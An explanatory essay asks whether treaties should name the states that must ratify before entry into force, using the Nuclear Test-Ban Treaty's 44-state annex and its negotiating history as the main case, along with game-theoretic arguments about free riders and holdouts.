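# Should a treaty name the states that must ratify before it takes effect?

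## How a treaty takes effect, and what it means to name a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. After negotiators finish the text of a multilateral treaty, one among many states, governments sign it and then ratify it, often over several years. The treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it when it enters into force, at a point set by the treaty itself. Most treaties enter into force once a set number of states have ratified, whichever states they are. A few list particular states that must all ratify first. The best-known list is in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which names 44 states and is still not in force. Such a list guarantees that a treaty cannot take effect without every state on it, which also means that any one of them can block it.

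### From signature to entry into force

Governments adopted the High Seas Treaty (officially the BBNJ Agreement, on marine life beyond national waters) on 19 June 2023 and opened it for signature that September. Signing expresses an intention to comply, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Signature, Ratification and Implementation of the BBNJ Agreement at the National Level* (2025). A state that has only signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime, but it does not yet have any of the treaty's own obligations.

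Ratification involves both domestic and international steps. At home, a government takes the treaty through the process its constitution requires, often including a vote in the legislature, and brings its own law into line. These domestic steps alone have no international effect. A state gives its consent internationally when it deposits an instrument of ratification with the treaty's depositary, which for the High Seas Treaty is the UN Secretary-General. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs this document. Some states use "acceptance" or "approval" instead, and a state that never signed the treaty can "accede" in a single step. All of these have the same legal effect, and people commonly call them all "ratification".

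States that ratify a treaty early have to wait for it to take effect. The BBNJ Agreement required 60 ratifications and then a further 120 days. Palau deposited the first instrument on 22 January 2024 and Sierra Leone the sixtieth on 19 September 2025, according to IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025). The treaty therefore entered into force on 17 January 2026. IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026) reports that it had 83 parties and 145 signatories that day, so at least 62 signatories had not joined.

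Palau had consented to the High Seas Treaty almost two years before it took effect. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, calls a state that has consented to a treaty a "contracting State", whether or not the treaty is in force. It calls that state a "party" once the treaty is in force for it. The High Seas Treaty took two years and four months to go from opening for signature to entry into force. Recent environmental treaties have averaged about four years, according to IDDRI's *The high seas biodiversity treaty*.

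### Why the treaty's own text sets the condition

Article 24 of the Vienna Convention leaves it almost entirely to the negotiating states to decide how and when a treaty takes effect. They can set the terms in the treaty itself or, if the text doesn't cover this, agree on them separately. International law sets no minimum number of ratifications. A 1956 convention on slavery needed two, and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed sixty.

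If a treaty has no provision on when it takes effect and the negotiators have agreed nothing else, the default in Article 24 applies, and the treaty enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented. This is in effect a named-state condition with every negotiator on the list. The United Nations notes in its handbook on treaties' final clauses that the default has never applied to any treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to get. Requiring every state to take part is more practical in small, closed groups, and the handbook cites the 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community as an example.

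A treaty's entry-into-force clause has to operate before the treaty is in force. Article 24(4) makes this possible by applying the provisions on consent, entry into force and the depositary's functions from the moment the negotiators adopt the text. States that ratify early and tire of waiting therefore cannot argue that the clause is not yet law. To change it, they would need a new agreement among the negotiating states.

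### Kinds of condition

Economists use the term "minimum participation rule" for any condition on which states, or how many, must join before a treaty takes effect. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) observe in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* that such rules are especially frequent in treaties on global commons, where each country has a strong incentive to leave the effort to others.

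The table gives one real clause for each of the main kinds. The tobacco, Kyoto and test-ban texts are in the United Nations handbook. The other two come from the 1956 founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, both of which the IAEA publishes.

| Kind of condition | Treaty | Words of the clause | Who must refuse in order to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
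| Count threshold | Framework Convention on Tobacco Control | "the fortieth instrument of ratification" | All but 39 of the eligible states |
| Weighted threshold | Kyoto Protocol (greenhouse gases) | "at least 55 per cent of the total carbon dioxide emissions for 1990" | Industrialised states with more than 45 per cent of that group's emissions |
| Named-state condition (full list) | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | "ratification by all States listed in Annex 2" | Any one of the 44 |
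| Partial list | IAEA Statute | "shall include at least three of the following States" (five names follow) | Any three of the five |
| Measurable trait | Convention on Nuclear Safety | "each having at least one nuclear installation which has achieved criticality" | All but 16 of the states with such a reactor |

The Kyoto Protocol, the IAEA Statute and the nuclear safety convention also require a minimum number of ratifications (55, 18 and 22), which the last column omits.

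Drafters can mix these kinds. The International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 required at least five exporting countries with 80 per cent of listed exports, and importers with 60 per cent of listed imports, so that neither side could start the agreement without the other. A trait can also be geographical. A 1984 protocol on air pollution required nineteen ratifications from within its European monitoring area, so the depositary could not count the instruments Canada and the United States had already sent in.

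A list of states often begins as a trait. The drafters of the test ban took the states that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the 1996 negotiating session, and wrote their names into an annex. Those names are then fixed, whereas if a treaty uses the trait itself, a state that starts its first reactor after the text is final can help bring the treaty into force. But somebody has to measure a trait or a share. Kyoto's drafters specified which emissions reports to use. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals required ratifiers to hold two thirds of "estimated global consumption" but didn't define the phrase, and the Secretary-General had to obtain confirmation from the parties' own information before announcing that the protocol was in force.

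### One clause, two jobs

An entry-into-force condition determines when a treaty takes effect and which states can prevent that by refusing to ratify. The number of ratifications required is a poor guide to who can block the treaty. Suppose a treaty is open to the 193 members of the United Nations. If it requires ratification by any 44 of them, 150 states would have to stay out to block it, but if it names the 44 states that must ratify, any one of those states can block it alone.

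A weighted threshold falls somewhere in between, depending on how concentrated the weight is. If ratifiers must hold a share *q* of the total, a state with more than 1 − *q* can block the treaty alone. Under Montreal's two-thirds threshold, any state with more than a third of consumption could do so. Drafters can therefore give a state a veto without naming it, perhaps unintentionally.

According to the United Nations handbook, treaties require ratification by specific categories of states to ensure that those with significant interests in the subject, the major financial contributors, or those crucial to carrying out the treaty "become parties from the outset". The handbook adds that this requirement normally delays entry into force.

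Naming a state in a treaty does not oblige it to ratify. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, so a listed state is as free to refuse as an unlisted one. The list instead affects the other states, which take on no obligations under the treaty until every listed state has ratified. Being listed gives a state a reason to ratify only if it wants the treaty to take effect.

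### Indispensable in fact, indispensable in law

Some states matter to a treaty whether or not a clause mentions them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the simplest model, in a passage from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Two neighbours agree to drain a meadow they own in common, and each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. With a thousand owners the job becomes nearly impossible, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

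Each of the two neighbours is *indispensable in fact* because the project is pointless without him, even if no contract says so. A state is in the same position if, say, it is one of only two that carry on the activity a treaty would limit. A state is *indispensable in law* when the entry-into-force clause prevents the treaty from taking effect until that state ratifies. A state can be indispensable in one sense but not the other. Under the High Seas Treaty's count, sixty states with no fishing fleet on the high seas could have brought the treaty into force, however much its success depends on the states that have one. The test ban's annex may err the other way, by requiring states that are not indispensable in fact. The list of required states published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes Peru and Slovakia alongside China, Russia and the United States. Few people would call a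 test ban pointless because Peru had stayed out, but if Peru had not ratified, it would have blocked the treaty as completely as any nuclear power could.

How indispensable a state is in fact is a judgement, usually a matter of degree, and it can change as states gain or lose the capacity in question. A clause that names the state makes it wholly indispensable in law for as long as the clause lasts. Where the two match exactly, naming the state does little harm, because the treaty would have been worth little without it anyway. But negotiators have to guess in advance whether they will match, and they disagree about how much a treaty can achieve while an important state is still outside it.

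### Free riders and holdouts

A free rider on a treaty is a state that benefits from other states' restraint without accepting the same limits. A resident of a large city who pays nothing towards the police is in a similar position. Whether everyone else pays or nobody does, one person's contribution won't change how safe the streets are, so the resident does better by keeping the money. If enough people reason this way, there is no police force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between cases where a few people contribute and others benefit from their efforts, and cases where nobody contributes. The second kind is still a free rider problem, even though nobody is free riding.

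A holdout is a state whose ratification is required and which withholds it, either to gain something or because it opposes the treaty. The familiar example is a landowner who will not sell. *Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use* (Miceli 2009) models a developer who needs two adjoining plots. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each plot is worth 100 to its owner, the two together are worth 240, and delay costs 10. If both owners sell now, they get 120 each. If one sells now and the other waits, the first gets 100 and the second, who holds the last plot the developer needs, gets 140. If both wait, they split what remains after the delay and get 115 each. Each owner does better by waiting, whatever the other does (140 rather than 120 if the other sells now, and 115 rather than 100 if the other waits). So both wait, and together they lose 10 to the delay.

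If a treaty takes effect after a set number of states ratify, a state that stays out may get a free ride, because the others can go ahead without it. If the treaty lists that state as one that must ratify, the treaty cannot start without it. The state can then no longer free-ride by staying out, but it gains a veto, which gives it leverage and a temptation to hold out.

Miceli's landowners differ from states in two relevant ways. First, they would all sell at some price, whereas a government may object to the treaty itself, and then no offer may be enough to persuade it. Second, a government can use its legal power of eminent domain to force a stubborn landowner to sell at market value, but nobody can force a state to ratify a treaty.

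There are three positions on whether a treaty should name the states that must ratify it before it takes effect. The first is to name the key states, so that no state bears the treaty's burdens until those states have joined. The second is to name none, because a treaty that most states want should not have to wait for the state that wants it least. The third is to require ratification by enough of the key states to make the treaty work, through a share or a partial list, without letting any one of them block it.

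## The dispute over the list in the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, whether for testing weapons or for digging canals. Its negotiators considered proposals of all three kinds between 1994 and 1996 and settled on the strictest. They wrote the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a standing forum that decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

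Eight states mattered most. Five were the nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, had stayed outside the NPT and could probably build and test a weapon. Most other states with nuclear technology had already promised not to make a bomb. The argument over entry into force was therefore mainly about whether to require ratification by the five, by all eight, or by no particular states.

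The fullest account is Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009). She reported on the talks from Geneva and later interviewed most of the main figures, including the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, and the British, Chinese, Russian, American and Indian ambassadors. She had also campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace and favoured a flexible clause, which may have influenced how she assigns blame.

### Five, eight or nobody in particular

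A Swedish draft of December 1993 required 40 ratifications, including those of the five nuclear-weapon states. *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom* (Johnson 1996), written during the talks, reports that the United States also preferred 40 states including the five. Australia and Indonesia proposed requiring ratification by any 60 states. Japan proposed any 30, expecting international pressure to bring in the others later.

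Britain, Russia and China wanted all eight. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, told the Conference in January 1994 that requiring only a set number of ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, offered "no guarantee of adherence by all—or indeed any" of the countries that mattered. He proposed requiring every member of the Conference to ratify. Russia proposed 65 states, including all those with nuclear reactors or research programmes. China wanted every member of the Conference plus every state known to have a reactor. France first sided with Britain, but moved towards the American position in 1996, after finishing its last series of tests.

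Britain's stated reason was that the treaty was meant to curb the spread of nuclear weapons and would not do so unless it bound India, Israel and Pakistan. Weston also thought the clause would push India to join. Pakistan had told the British government that it would join if India's ratification was a condition, and he thought India would find it untenable to be alone outside the treaty. This theory failed almost at once, when Pakistan voted for the treaty in September 1996 but declined to sign it until India did. Other diplomats suspected a grudge. One called the clause "Britain's Revenge" on the United States, whose testing moratorium had stopped Britain from using the Nevada test site for at least three planned warhead tests. Weston later confirmed to Johnson that the Ministry of Defence had driven the policy more than the Foreign Office, which is consistent with a grudge but far from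 proof of one.

China's motive was to keep its neighbour India from gaining the status of a nuclear power or becoming a serious military competitor. Russia's motive is less clear, since India was no great threat to it. Johnson suggests that Moscow wanted to be sure that China would join, and feared that it would stay out if India did. An article in The Strategist, by a former disarmament adviser to the New Zealand government, similarly reports that Russia would not join without China's acquiescence.

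The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) also records more cynical speculation that Britain, Russia and China wanted an "easy exit". If they expected India to refuse, they could sign, take credit for signing, and resume testing years later on the ground that the treaty had never taken effect. The institute thought this might seem far-fetched. Britain's ratification in 1998 and Russia's in 2000 also count against it.

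After her interviews, Johnson concluded that none of the three states, Britain, China and Russia, would have rejected the treaty over a slightly less rigid clause, although she had reported in June 1996 that Russia and Britain had made the eight a "treaty-breaker". The evidence is best for Britain, because London eventually told Weston to be more flexible. The Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, described inspections and peaceful nuclear explosions as make-or-break issues, and China gave ground on both, but he never described the list that way. For Russia, the evidence is a memo that a former American official described to Johnson, in which Moscow reportedly proposed that if the Conference missed its deadline, the five should conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. The Russian ambassador, Grigori Berdennikov, had heard "something" of such a memo but seemed to doubt its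 authenticity, and Ramaker knew nothing of it.

### The ways out that the negotiators dropped

Most members of the Conference expected a compromise, with a list of states and some means of getting round it. Several delegations proposed one.

The United States suggested that the treaty could take effect once 95 per cent of the listed states had ratified. It also suggested a "waiver conference", at which the states that had ratified could set the condition aside if the treaty was not in force after two years, provided that the five nuclear-weapon states were among them. Mexico called this "multi-hostage taking", because each of the five would still have a veto, but China objected that the proposal discriminated against the five.

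Australia looked for a model in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. That treaty required ratification by every state in the zone, but let each state that ratified waive the requirement for itself. Brazil and Argentina, then nuclear rivals, could therefore delay ratifying without preventing the treaty from taking effect for their neighbours. Other delegations doubted that such a waiver would work for a test ban, which needed a shared monitoring system that no state could start alone. In February 1996 Australia tried again, proposing a waiver conference that didn't depend on the five. Iran proposed requiring ratification by any 65 of the 68 states with past or present nuclear capabilities.

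Austria proposed that if the treaty was not in force two years after the first ratification, the states that had ratified could agree to apply some or all of it provisionally among themselves. The United States objected most strongly, arguing that a provisionally applied treaty would lack full legal force, and that nobody could use it to inspect a suspected violator that didn't cooperate.

These proposals got little sustained attention. For two years negotiators assumed that entry into force would be easy to settle at the end, as it had been with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Campaigners ignored the issue too. Michael Krepon, an American arms control expert who tried to organise a high-level appeal to the White House, found it hard to interest anyone in what looked like a procedural point.

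### Why eight states became 44

In March 1996 the British delegation suggested a formula that covered only the five nuclear-weapon states and India, Israel and Pakistan. The formula didn't name them. It referred to the states on the IAEA's list that had no legal obligation to forgo nuclear weapons, and everybody could see which states those were.

Few states liked the proposed list of eight, which comprised the five recognised nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan. India and Israel complained that it singled them out. Egypt and other Arab states would accept nothing that might legitimise Israel's nuclear status. Japan and South Africa feared that grouping the three with the five would blur the NPT's distinction between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Some of the five disliked the list because it diluted their own standing. Israel was willing to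 be named among more than 40 states, but a list of eight would have made it harder to maintain its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it had nuclear weapons.

The strict side therefore needed a criterion that included the eight without appearing to target them, and any such criterion also included dozens of states whose ratification nobody had thought essential. When Ramaker issued his first full draft on 28 May, he used the 37 states that would host certain monitoring stations or laboratories. He later told Johnson that he had meant this as a placeholder, to push delegations to find something better. Dutch officials added that China and Russia had refused to work from any text without a strict clause. But at the time, Ramaker had told the Conference that the formula "seems to indicate the way forward". Berdennikov announced that Russia was satisfied with the clause and regarded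 it as final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it.

On 20 June Ramaker proposed a way for the treaty to take effect without ratification by all 37 listed states. They would have five years to ratify. If they had not all done so, 75 ratifications by any states would bring the treaty into force automatically, unless a state that had ratified asked for a conference. The conference could then decide by a two-thirds majority to bring the treaty into force. A state worried about a particular neighbour could put off its own obligations. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the idea, while the United States, Israel, Japan and India showed interest.

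A meeting on the evening of 26 June might have saved Ramaker's way out, but it went badly. Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". The Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, replied that India was no longer a colony. Weston also told Germany and Japan, which opposed the strict clause, that their only role in the treaty was to pay for it, a remark he later regretted. The Mexican moderator took the silence that followed as a lack of support for Ramaker's way out, and asked each delegation whether it could accept the clause in the May draft. Most of them thought he was asking whether they had instructions to oppose it, and only India said no.

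American pressure came in late June. On 28 June, a group of scientists and former officials, including the former Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, got a promise from the White House that President Clinton would seek a more flexible clause. British officials at the G7 summit in Lyon (27 to 29 June) telephoned Weston and told him to compromise. But on 28 June Ramaker tabled his revised treaty and declared the negotiations over. His text replaced the earlier list of 37 states with the 44 states, all with reactors, that now make up Annex 2. The Clinton administration decided that reopening the text was too risky.

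Negotiators had refused to reopen the treaty text for India, but they then reopened it to settle a dispute with China over how many votes should be needed to approve an inspection. India noticed the difference in treatment.

### India's objection

In January 1996 India proposed that the treaty take effect only after all its parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. It argued that a test ban would otherwise freeze the existing inequality, since the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had data from hundreds of tests and could keep improving their weapons in laboratories. India knew that the five would never accept this condition.

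Ghose told the Conference on 20 June that India could not subscribe to the treaty in its present form. She added that India would accept no wording that affected "our sovereign right to decide" whether to join. On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the planned monitoring system. The May draft had listed India because of those stations, so the withdrawal removed the reason for listing it, but two days later the new criterion put it back on the list.

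On 8 August Ghose proposed that the treaty take effect once any 65 states had ratified it, which would let the states that wanted it go ahead without India. India would still not sign, but it dropped its earlier demand that entry into force wait for a disarmament timetable. Ghose warned that India would block consensus if the text still required India's ratification. The text kept that requirement, and India refused to let the Conference adopt the treaty. India and Iran then blocked the Conference from sending the UN in New York even a procedural report that left the treaty out.

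The May draft made India's ratification a condition more than three weeks before India announced that it would not join, as the account of that draft by ORF, an Indian think tank, shows. The list of 44 came after the announcement. Indian accounts usually give a simpler order. In ORF's *CTBT remains an elusive goal*, India announces that it will not join and is ready to stand aside, a small group of countries then lists it by name, and India has "no choice" but to block. The Strategist gives a similar sequence.

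According to UNODA's summary, India objected that the clause had no precedent in multilateral practice and ran against customary international law. The claim about customary law is weak, because a listed state remains free to refuse, as Ramaker put on record. India also worried that a provision for later conferences on "measures" to speed up ratification might mean sanctions, but Ramaker ruled that out too. The clause had some precedent, since the partial test ban of 1963 had required ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and the NPT had required the same three plus 40 others. But those three wanted the treaties, and the NPT's drafters left out China and France, which refused to join until 1992. Naming a state that had already said it would refuse was much odder. Ghose drew the obvious conclusion in July, saying that countries that insisted on listing India "did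 not want the Treaty to enter into force".

### Would India have stayed out anyway?

Stephen Ledogar, who led the American delegation, blamed most of the trouble on Indian domestic politics. In an oral history in ADST's *long incomplete road comprehensive test ban treaty* (2016), he recalled that India's pro-nuclear party was increasingly likely to come to power and that at least some Indian political leaders wanted to resume testing. He admitted that he did not fully understand Indian politics, but the timing supports his account. In December 1995, American newspapers reported that India was preparing for a nuclear test. In May 1996, a government led by that party, the BJP, held office for 12 days and, according to later reports, authorised nuclear tests. Both events came before Ramaker's draft of 28 May. India also declined to work with other non-aligned states on stronger disarmament language,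 which it would probably have done if that language had been its real condition for accepting the treaty.

These dates also count against The Strategist's larger claim that the pressure on India helped bring about its nuclear tests of May 1998. The pressure may have made the tests more popular in India, but India had plans for them before the list existed.

India's refusal to sign and its veto in the Conference need separate explanations. India would very probably have refused to sign under any clause on offer, but the veto looks like a result of the list. Ghose made the veto conditional on the list, India had shown interest in Ramaker's five-year escape even though that formula still named it, and the offer of 8 August would have let the treaty go ahead without India. Kimball (2025), in *Jaap Ramaker (1939-2024)*, gives the lack of disarmament pledges as the ostensible reason for the veto.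 That was certainly India's reason for staying out, but it doesn't explain why India proposed a clause that would have let others have the treaty without those pledges.

In early June, George Perkovich, an American analyst of India's nuclear policy, had written in a memo to those involved that making entry into force depend on India was "self defeating" if India was unlikely to join. The list gave a veto to a state that didn't want the treaty and could not otherwise have stopped it.

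India's veto in the Conference delayed the treaty by less than three weeks. On 22 August, moments before the session closed, the Belgian ambassador slipped a request into a speech of thanks, asking the Conference to issue the text as an official document. Australia then took the document to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign, "not now, nor later", and that with this clause the treaty would never enter into force.

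The first half of that prediction nearly proved wrong, even though the clause that Ghose had called an insuperable objection had not changed. After its tests in 1998, India declared a moratorium, and its foreign minister wrote that since India already accepted the substance of the treaty, "all that remains is its actual signature". Frontline (1999), an Indian magazine, judged that the government would have signed if it had not fallen first.

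### The record since 1996

The United Nations opened the treaty for signature on 24 September 1996, and all five nuclear-weapon states signed that day. Britain and France ratified together in April 1998. According to Frontline, 44 states had ratified by mid-September 1999, but only 21 of them were Annex 2 states.

In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority. By then 155 states had signed it, as Kimball (1999) notes in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*. No American president has put the treaty to a vote since. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

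Some 178 states, including Russia, had ratified the treaty by mid-2023, and 187 had signed it by the start of 2025. Among the Annex 2 states, ThePrint counted 41 signatures and 36 ratifications. That count includes Russia, which is no longer a ratifier, so 35 ratifications remain and nine are missing. Of those nine states, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not.

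Changing the clause now would be difficult. John Holum, a senior American arms control official, said in 1998 that the states that had ratified could in theory adopt a treaty identical except for its entry-into-force condition. He thought this would be very hard in practice, because the clause came out of intense negotiations and Britain and France, which had ratified the week before, held strong views on it. The Strategist adds that many existing parties might not sign a second time.

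### What a different clause would have done

Judging by the ratification record, the treaty would still not be in force if the negotiators had adopted the American preference, which was to require ratification by the five nuclear-weapon states plus a number of others. The table applies the main proposals of 1993 to 1996 to states' actual ratifications.

| Proposal | Condition | Result on actual ratifications |
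|---|---|---|
| Japan | Any 30 states | In force by September 1999 |
| Australia and Indonesia | Any 60 | In force by the end of 2008 at the latest |
| India, August 1996 | Any 65 | In force by the end of 2008 at the latest |
| Ramaker, June 1996 | 37 named states or, after five years, any 75 | Probably in force by the end of 2008, but ratifiers could have delayed it |
| Sweden and the United States | 40, including the five | Never in force: China and the United States missing throughout |
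| Britain, March 1996 | The five plus India, Israel and Pakistan | Never in force: at least five of the eight missing |
| United States, alternative | 95 per cent of listed states | Never in force: at most 36 of the 44, or 82 per cent |
| Iran | Any 65 of 68 listed states | Never in force: at least eight missing |
| Adopted text | All 44 | Never in force: at least eight missing |

The 2008 dates are conservative, based on the 148 ratifications that Johnson's book records for the end of that year. The 95 per cent row uses the list of 44, but the IAEA's longer list of 68 would give the same result.

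None of the proposals that required both China and the United States to ratify would have brought the treaty into force. The two that allowed a few states not to ratify would also have failed, because too many have not ratified. Under "five plus a number", the treaty would have had three of its five required ratifications from 2000 to 2023 and would now have two.

The table assumes that states would have ratified just as they did even under a plain count. When Britain and France ratified in 1998, the treaty could not take effect without China and the United States. Under a plain count, it could soon have bound them while China and the United States stayed free to test, so Britain and France might have ratified later or not at all. The dozens of states with no nuclear programme had less reason to hesitate, so a count of 60 or 65 would probably still have been met.

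A "five plus a number" clause would probably not have changed the American vote. The opponents' main arguments in 1999 were that other states could cheat undetected and that the American arsenal would decay without tests, and neither depends on the entry-into-force clause. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, did cite India's tests, saying they had shown the treaty to be "scarcely more than a sham", but a clause that left India out is unlikely to have reassured him.

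The length of the list may still have made a small difference. If the treaty had required ratification by the five plus a set number of other states, then at any time between 2000 and 2023 an American ratification would have left only China's outstanding. Johnson's conference paper *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* reports that Chinese officials told her in 2012 that Beijing would be ready to ratify once it was clear that the United States would. A president could therefore have told the Senate that its vote would probably bring the treaty into force and create the right to inspect suspicious sites. With 44 names on the list, the treaty would still have needed ratification by Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The Acronym Institute had warned in 1997 that senators might use the treaty's poor prospects as a reason not to consider it. The longer list probably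 didn't account for the 18 or so votes by which ratification failed, and nobody can show that it did.

Most of the delay so far therefore comes from requiring the United States and China to ratify, which even the shortest serious list would have done. Including the other states caused different problems. It provoked India's veto in Geneva and allowed states that few had thought essential to a test ban to block its entry into force. Bangladesh complained in August 1996 that it was on the list even though it had renounced nuclear weapons, and that as one of the poorest countries it would have to decide on ratification by "budgetary arithmetic". It did ratify. If the United States and China ever ratify too, the length of the list will then delay the treaty, because the remaining states on it will still have to ratify.

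The delay also made it easier for Russia to withdraw its ratification. Once the test ban is in force, a party can leave only if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Because the treaty was not in force, Russia did not have to make that case. Russia would have been just as free to withdraw under the American formula, because the treaty would still not have been in force without the United States and China.

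## The case for naming: it binds the states that matter and protects those that ratify early

The nuclear test ban, opened for signature in 1996, still has not taken effect because some of the states it lists have not ratified it, but there were sensible reasons for listing them. A limit does little if the main actors stay outside it, and few governments will accept a limit that leaves a rival free. Naming the states that must ratify addresses both problems. Because the treaty does not take effect until they have all ratified, a government that wants it can ratify early without putting itself at a disadvantage.

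### Why the main actors have to be in

If a treaty takes effect once a set number of states ratify it, as with the High Seas Treaty, states that do little or none of the activity it limits can bring it into force on their own. The treaty would then have parties, meetings and a secretariat, while the activity went on much as before.

The Kyoto Protocol came close to this, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* by the economist Barrett (2008). China, India and other developing countries joined because the protocol didn't require them to cut their emissions. Russia joined because it received more emission allowances than it needed. The United States, which would have had to make real cuts, stayed out.

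An absent state can also undo part of what the others achieve. If only some countries limit their emissions, industries that burn a lot of carbon become more competitive in the others, and emissions there rise. Economists call this trade leakage. After the United States announced it would not ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan worried about leakage. They insisted on generous credit for their "sinks", such as forests that absorb carbon, before they would ratify, and this credit weakened their commitments.

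The problem is worse with weapons. A state outside a climate treaty benefits from other states' efforts, but a state outside an arms treaty can also use the time to overtake them. Britain publicly made roughly this argument for a strict clause in the test ban.

### Ratifying without going first

A government may favour a treaty and still not want to be the first to accept its limits. If it restrains itself and the others don't, it is worse off than if nobody had acted. Barrett told Inside Climate News that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute" (*Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*). *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a political science paper, treats minimum participation rules as a response to states' uncertainty about whether others are willing to cooperate.

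The assurance comes from making each state's obligations depend on the others' ratifications. *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of the third assessment report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, describes the mechanism. If a treaty needs 20 ratifications, the tenth state to ratify takes on no obligations yet and gets no benefit. When the twentieth state ratifies, the treaty binds all 20 at once.

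If a treaty requires only a set number of ratifications, an early ratifier knows how many other states the treaty will bind but not which ones. If the treaty names the ratifier's rivals, the ratifier doesn't have to comply with the limits until they do too. A government can therefore ratify while it has the votes at home, even if a rival's legislature will need another five years.

The Europeans have tried to get similar protection by attaching conditions to their own climate offers. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy, provided that the other rich countries of the OECD adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto conference it offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if those countries did the same, but it settled for 8 per cent. Barrett cites these offers as evidence that conditional promises do little to change what other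 states do, and he thinks the same of Kyoto's entry-into-force condition. But the condition on the tax did protect the Europeans from having to pay a tax that their competitors had escaped, which suggests that conditions are better at reassuring states that already want to act than at persuading others to join them.

A list also makes public which states have not ratified. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but by 2004 emissions had risen by 32 per cent. Barrett remarks that a global target makes everyone responsible, and so in practice no one. A count threshold has a similar weakness, since any of a hundred absent states could supply the missing ratification. With a list, journalists and diplomats can name the states that are holding up the treaty. But eight of the nine states missing from the test ban have withstood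 this pressure since the 1990s.

### A game with five states

A small game with five equal states shows what the condition changes. A state gives up 6 by restraining itself, and its restraint is worth 2 to each of the five states, including itself. If *k* states join the treaty and restrain themselves, each member gets 2*k* − 6 and each outsider gets 2*k*.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All five together |
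|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | – | 20 |

Suppose the treaty has no condition and binds each state as soon as it ratifies. The first state to ratify loses 4, and members come out ahead only once there are four of them. Even then, each state does better outside. If the other four are members, a state gets 4 by joining and 8 by staying out. A member that leaves always saves 6 and loses only 2. All five states can work this out, so none joins and each gets 0, although each would have got 4 if all had joined.

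Now suppose the treaty takes effect only if all five states ratify. Once the other four have ratified, the last state gets 4 by joining and 0 by staying out, because the treaty can't take effect without it. If another state still hasn't ratified, ratifying changes nothing. A state therefore never loses by ratifying, and it gains if it is the last of the five to do so.

This doesn't quite guarantee that all five will join. If every state expects the others to stay out, none expects to gain by ratifying. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, find the same possibility in a similar game, but argue that such a stalemate is unstable because nobody would lose by joining.

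If the treaty takes effect once any four of the five states ratify, it ends up with four members and one free rider. Each member gets 2 and the free rider gets 8. No member will leave, since that would end the treaty and reduce its payoff from 2 to 0. The free rider won't join, since that would reduce its payoff from 8 to 4.

Every state would like to be that outsider. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) shows that if states in such a game decide one after another, the first stay out and leave the last to ratify. In the five-state game, the first state refuses and the other four then have to ratify to get anything. *Not It* (McEvoy) points out that most coalitions formed to provide a public good (something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it) don't need every user to take part, which gives people a reason to free-ride. So an any-four rule rewards a state for refusing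 early, while an all-five rule does not, at least if every state wants the treaty and believes the others will keep to the rule.

If only five states existed, requiring five ratifications would be the same as naming all five. Real treaties are open to almost 200 states. If five of them carry on nearly all of the activity a treaty restricts, five others that do none of it could bring the treaty into force. Each of the big states would then do better by staying out, just as it would if the treaty had no condition for taking effect. Supporters therefore want the treaty to name the required states, or at least to set a criterion that picks out those whose restraint matters.

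### When states choose the rule themselves

States also negotiate the participation rule, and even those that hope to free-ride may accept it. Carraro and colleagues model the choice in three stages. States first agree on the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies, such as how much pollution to cut. At each stage, they take the later stages into account. In the outcome, all the states accept a minimum that sustains the treaty, though only some of them sign.

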